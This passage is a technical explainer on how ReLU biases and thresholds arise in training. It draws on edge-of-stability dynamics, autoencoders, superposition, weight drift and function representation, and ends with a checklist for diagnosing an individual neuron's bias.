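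This account concerns only the size of the biases, and would be equally true if half of them became positive and half negative. Hanin and Rolnick leave the effect of training on the distribution of biases to future work, so evidence about their sign has to come from elsewhere.

### A threshold against noise

A negative bias can stop small random fluctuations from activating a neuron. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied how training produces such a bias. Each input was a list of 200 numbers, all containing Gaussian noise, with a signal of +3 or −3 added to one number at a random position. The task was to find the sign of the signal.

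The network had two neurons for each position, with weights 1 and −1, so one responded to high values and the other to low values. All 400 neurons shared one bias b, which started at zero. The neurons with weight 1 shared one outgoing weight, and those with weight −1 shared another. The training set had 300 examples.

With b = 0, one neuron in each pair is active, so 199 of the 200 active neurons respond only to noise. If the outgoing weights in each pair are equal and opposite, the network adds up the 200 numbers. With noise of variance 1 in each number, a signal of 3 is added to total noise with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. With b = −2, noise activates only about 9 neurons on average, and the signal still activates its neuron 84% of the time.

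Gradient descent made the bias clearly negative only when the learning rate was above about 8π/d², where d is the number of inputs (about 0.0006 for d = 200). Ahn and colleagues kept the learning rate times the number of steps constant, so the higher rates did not mean more training. At rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025, the bias hardly moved. At 0.0025 it fell noticeably, but the error no longer decreased steadily and the sum of the outgoing weights swung back and forth. Accuracy on new examples rose with the learning rate.

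To explain this, Ahn and colleagues approximate early training with a model of only two quantities, the bias b and the sum of the outgoing weights, A. If g(b) is the average output of a neuron that receives only noise, the network's average output is A·g(b). Since the two signs are equally common, any average output other than zero adds to the error. Gradient descent reduces this error by moving A towards zero and by lowering b, which makes g(b) smaller. The bias never rises in this model, whatever the sign of A, and stops falling when A reaches zero.

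With small steps, A shrinks smoothly to zero before the bias has moved far, and the final bias is only of order 1/d² below zero. With large steps, A overshoots. When A is close to zero, each step multiplies it by approximately

1 − ηd²g(b)²/2,

where η is the learning rate. At b = 0, g(b) is about 0.4. A learning rate of 6π/d² gives a factor of −0.5, so A changes sign at each step but halves in size. A rate of 10π/d² gives −1.5, so A changes sign and grows by half. These swings keep lowering the bias until g(b) is small enough for them to die out. The dividing line is 8π/d², where the factor at b = 0 is exactly −1. For a rate of 10π/d², the final bias is below −0.087. For 200 inputs and a rate of 0.0025, the same formula puts it below about −0.49.

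The proof covers only this simplified model, in which the network is given the directions that can contain the signal. In another experiment, a network with 2,000 neurons had to learn 100 such directions from 20,000 examples, and its shared bias also fell further at a higher learning rate.

Ahn and colleagues then trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They used all the training images at every step, without momentum or weight decay. The median bias in the last convolutional layer fell while the network's average output swung back and forth, as in the simple model. They saw similar results with all ten classes and batches of 100 or 1,000 images. In those runs, higher learning rates also gave sparser activations.

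In the photograph experiments, the biases fell and the swings occurred together, but this doesn't show that the swings caused the fall or that the inputs below the threshold were noise. If you can retrain a network, comparing several learning rates is a useful test. If the swings do cause the fall, the biases should stay close to zero below some learning rate. If batch normalisation comes before the ReLU, as in the standard ResNet-18, the learned shift β acts as the bias.

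### Selection among overlapping features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from the outputs of its hidden units. In *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) observed that hidden biases tend to become large and negative when training includes a constraint such as a sparsity penalty or deliberate damage to the inputs. Their two examples use small colour patches from CIFAR-10, and one is a ReLU autoencoder trained with half the patch values set to zero.

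Konda and colleagues explain negative biases in autoencoders by the two functions of a hidden unit. Whether the unit is active determines whether its weight vector contributes to the reconstruction, and its output determines by how much. A negative bias makes the unit active for fewer inputs. If all inputs have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and the unit is active only on a cap centred on the direction of its weight vector. Konda and colleagues argue that this selectivity helps training, particularly when there are more hidden units than input dimensions, because each unit then learns a more localised feature.

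The same bias distorts the second function, because an active unit outputs w·x + b instead of w·x. Suppose an autoencoder has one input and one hidden unit, and uses the same weight to compute the unit's output and to reconstruct the input. With weight 1 and no bias, it reproduces every positive input exactly, but with weight 2 and bias −3, an active unit gives the reconstruction 2(2x − 3) = 4x − 6, which equals x only at x = 2. Adding a constant to the reconstruction can correct the error for one set of active units, but different sets generally need different constants.

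Konda and colleagues therefore separate the two functions. During training, their unit is a JumpReLU with zero bias and a threshold of 1, which outputs w·x if w·x exceeds 1 and zero otherwise. After training, they remove the threshold and use an ordinary ReLU without a bias. A JumpReLU can thus be highly selective without a negative bias, so its threshold should be read together with its bias.

To test the effect on encoding, they trained an autoencoder with S-shaped hidden units on whole CIFAR-10 images, then replaced those units with zero-bias ReLUs and trained a linear classifier on their outputs. The replacement greatly improved classification, but it changed the shape of the response as well as the bias, so the bias may not account for the whole gain. After further training with labels, the new training method made little difference to the best accuracy, which was 64.1% for a network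 based on their new units and 63.9% for one based on a conventional autoencoder.

Superposition is a related reason for selectivity. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. As a result, one feature partly activates the units for others, which is called interference.

For example, suppose five features have unit vectors in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, and each feature has a ReLU unit whose weights equal its vector. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the five pre-activations with zero bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0. A bias of −0.31 also brings the two false positives of 0.31 to 0, but it lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69.

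This works only if features rarely occur together. If the first and third features are both present, each lowers the other's pre-activation by 0.81. The bias then turns both of their units off, and the only active unit is the one for the second feature, which is absent. The benefit of a negative bias therefore depends on how often features occur together as well as on the angles between them.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) adds a ReLU and a learnable bias to its model to manage this interference. According to the paper, the ReLU can correct negative interference because the true signals are never negative. Subtracting a threshold is the simplest way to remove the positive interference that remains.

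Biases in a sparse autoencoder can also become negative if the training loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the units' outputs. Raising a unit's bias by a small amount raises the penalty by λ times that amount on every input that activates the unit. Each such input therefore lowers the bias by ηλ in a gradient step, where η is the learning rate, unless the reconstruction error opposes the change. The penalty also pushes the unit's weights to reduce its output, so it can make a unit sparse without making its bias very negative.

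One can tell whether a negative bias filters out noise or suppresses interference by setting it to zero and collecting the inputs that newly activate the neuron. These inputs lie between the old and new boundaries. If many of them contain other features whose vectors are less than 90 degrees from the neuron's weight vector, the bias was suppressing interference. If they share only a small positive w·x, noise is the more likely explanation.

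### Positive biases that keep a neuron linear

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a model with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose biases all became positive in training. The model learned to reproduce its inputs, a task that doesn't require the ReLU, and the positive biases kept the neurons in the range where they are linear. For example, if an input x runs from −1 to 1, a neuron with weight 1 and bias 1 outputs x + 1, and the next layer can subtract the 1.

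In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a model with no biases but enough features imitated a bias by averaging over many of those features. A neuron can therefore be always on without having a positive bias. To avoid always-on neurons, the paper switches to networks that compute absolute values, which have to use the bend in the ReLU because the absolute value of x is max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

A positive bias supports this explanation only if the neuron is active on nearly all the data. If it is, replacing its output with w·x + b should hardly change the network's predictions.

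### Weights that drift negative

Neurons can also become mostly inactive because their weights fall. Shvetsov and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, the gradient of the error with respect to an active neuron's pre-activation is positive on average, so gradient descent tends to lower these pre-activations at first. The proof covers squared error and, approximately, cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification.

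For squared error, let f be the network's output, y the target, h the neuron's output, and v the rate at which f changes with h. The gradient of the error with respect to h is v·(f − y). At the start of training, v is random, averages zero and is independent of y, so v·y averages zero. But f includes the neuron's own contribution, hv, so v·f includes h(v·v), which is positive when the neuron is active, and the other neurons' contributions do not cancel it on average. In other words, an untrained network's output is noise, and lowering an active neuron's output usually reduces it.

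The gradient for each weight is this number multiplied by the weight's input. Inputs from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so on average the weights fall. In Shvetsov and colleagues' experiments, first-layer weights did not drift, because their inputs had not passed through an activation function. The gradient for a bias is the same number multiplied by 1, so biases should also fall at first, including those in the first layer.

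The drift also appeared when both the inputs and the targets were random numbers. It was fastest in the first steps of training and then levelled off, and momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, made it much faster. After training, Shvetsov and colleagues measured how often pre-activations were negative in networks with ReLUs:

| Network | Negative pre-activations (%) |
|---|---|
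| simple network, no normalisation | 70.8 |
| simple network, RMSNorm | 68.4 |
| simple network, layer normalisation | 68.6 |
| MaxViT-Tiny, an image classifier | 79.8 |
| GPT-nano, a language model | 89.0 |
| ResNet, batch normalisation | 43.6 |

The share was typically between 60% and 80% across all the activation functions tested. Batch normalisation is the exception because it subtracts each neuron's own average. Layer normalisation subtracts a single average across the neurons for each input, so an individual neuron can still be negative on most inputs.

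These percentages don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the biases, but a small drift in the weights can be enough to make a neuron inactive on most inputs. Suppose a neuron without a bias receives 500 independent inputs from a ReLU layer whose pre-activations are standard Gaussian. Each input averages 0.4. If the neuron's weights have a typical size of 0.063 and a mean of −0.003, its average pre-activation is 500 × 0.4 × (−0.003) = −0.6. The standard deviation is about 0.83, so the neuron is inactive on about 77% of inputs. The mean weight is less than a twentieth of the typical weight in size, so it would be easy to miss in a histogram.

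A neuron that fires rarely therefore doesn't necessarily have a negative bias. It may not detect anything rare either, since the weights drift the same way on random data, where there is nothing to detect. But the proof strictly applies only at the start of training, and later training can give particular neurons a more useful threshold.

### What the target function requires

Another approach is to ask which biases a network needs in order to represent a given function. Lee (2026), in *Explicit integral representations and quantitative bounds for two-layer ReLU networks*, shows that infinitely many ReLU neurons with zero or negative biases, plus a constant, can represent any polynomial exactly. The construction is based on a version of Taylor's theorem. For a smooth function g of one number t ≥ 0,

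g(t) = g(0) + g′(0)t + ∫₀^∞ g″(s) max(0, t − s) ds.

Each term max(0, t − s) is a neuron with weight 1 and bias −s. For g(t) = t², the second derivative is 2, and the integral adds up ramps starting at every point from zero upwards. Their combined slope at t is 2t, which matches the derivative of t². Neurons with weight −1 cover negative t in the same way. Lee extends this to several inputs by averaging over directions. In the resulting network, the origin is never on a neuron's active side.

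This shows that non-positive biases are sufficient, not that they are necessary. For example, max(0, x − 1) equals x − 1 + max(0, 1 − x), so a neuron with bias +1 can replace one with bias −1 if other neurons supply x and the constant −1. Lee also gives a second representation, which multiplies the network's output by a fixed Gaussian function and uses biases of both signs.

Lee trained small networks to see whether their biases resembled those in the first representation. The target was the squared distance from a point c, and the data were centred on c. With c at the origin, most biases were negative. With c three units from the origin, some were negative and some positive.

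The change of origin can explain this. If a neuron's bias is −0.5 relative to the centre of the data, c, and w·c is −1, its raw bias is +0.5. Both results are therefore consistent with biases that are mostly negative relative to the data. Lee does not present the experiments as conclusive, and pre-activations generally fall early in training, which could also have contributed to the negative biases.

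### Check the causes in order

For an individual neuron, the following order rules out the simplest explanations first:

1. Recentre the bias by computing b + w·μ, where μ is the mean of the neuron's inputs. If its sign differs from that of b, the sign of the raw bias depends on where the origin happens to be. With batch normalisation, use β.
2. Divide the result by the standard deviation of z to get the standardised offset. If it is near zero, the boundary passes close to the data mean, and there may be no strong threshold to explain.
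3. Inspect the mean weight. Multiply it by the number of inputs and by their overall average, and compare the result with w·μ. If the two are similar and negative, a general downward drift of the weights may account for much of the offset. If they differ, particular weights matter more.
4. Subtract the initial bias from the final one. Only the difference needs an explanation based on training.

Suppose a neuron in a deeper layer has 100 inputs that each average 0.5, a mean weight of −0.04 and a bias of −0.5. Then w·μ is 100 × 0.5 × (−0.04) = −2, and the recentred bias is −2.5. If z has a standard deviation of 1.25, the offset is −2.5 / 1.25 = −2, and the neuron is active on about 2.3% of Gaussian data. Setting the bias to zero would raise that share only to 5.5%, so the weights account for most of the sparse firing.

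The last check matters because some networks start with nonzero biases. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias*, study networks with one hidden layer whose biases all start at the same large negative value. (They subtract the bias, so it is positive in their notation.) They prove that, in a wide enough network, the weights and biases change so little that activation stays sparse throughout training. Their bound on the change in each bias is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons.

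For a network of width m = 10,000, Yang and colleagues' theorem allows a starting bias as low as about −2.15. With standard Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, each neuron has a 1.6% chance of being active at the start. The theorem may need a much wider network, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such widths are unrealistic. Even so, a negative bias in a trained network can be largely left over from initialisation.

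If a bias is exactly zero because it started there and never changed, the neuron may have been dead throughout training, or the bias may come before batch normalisation, which cancels it. Running the training data through the neuron distinguishes these cases, because a dead neuron never activates, while one with batch normalisation may activate often.
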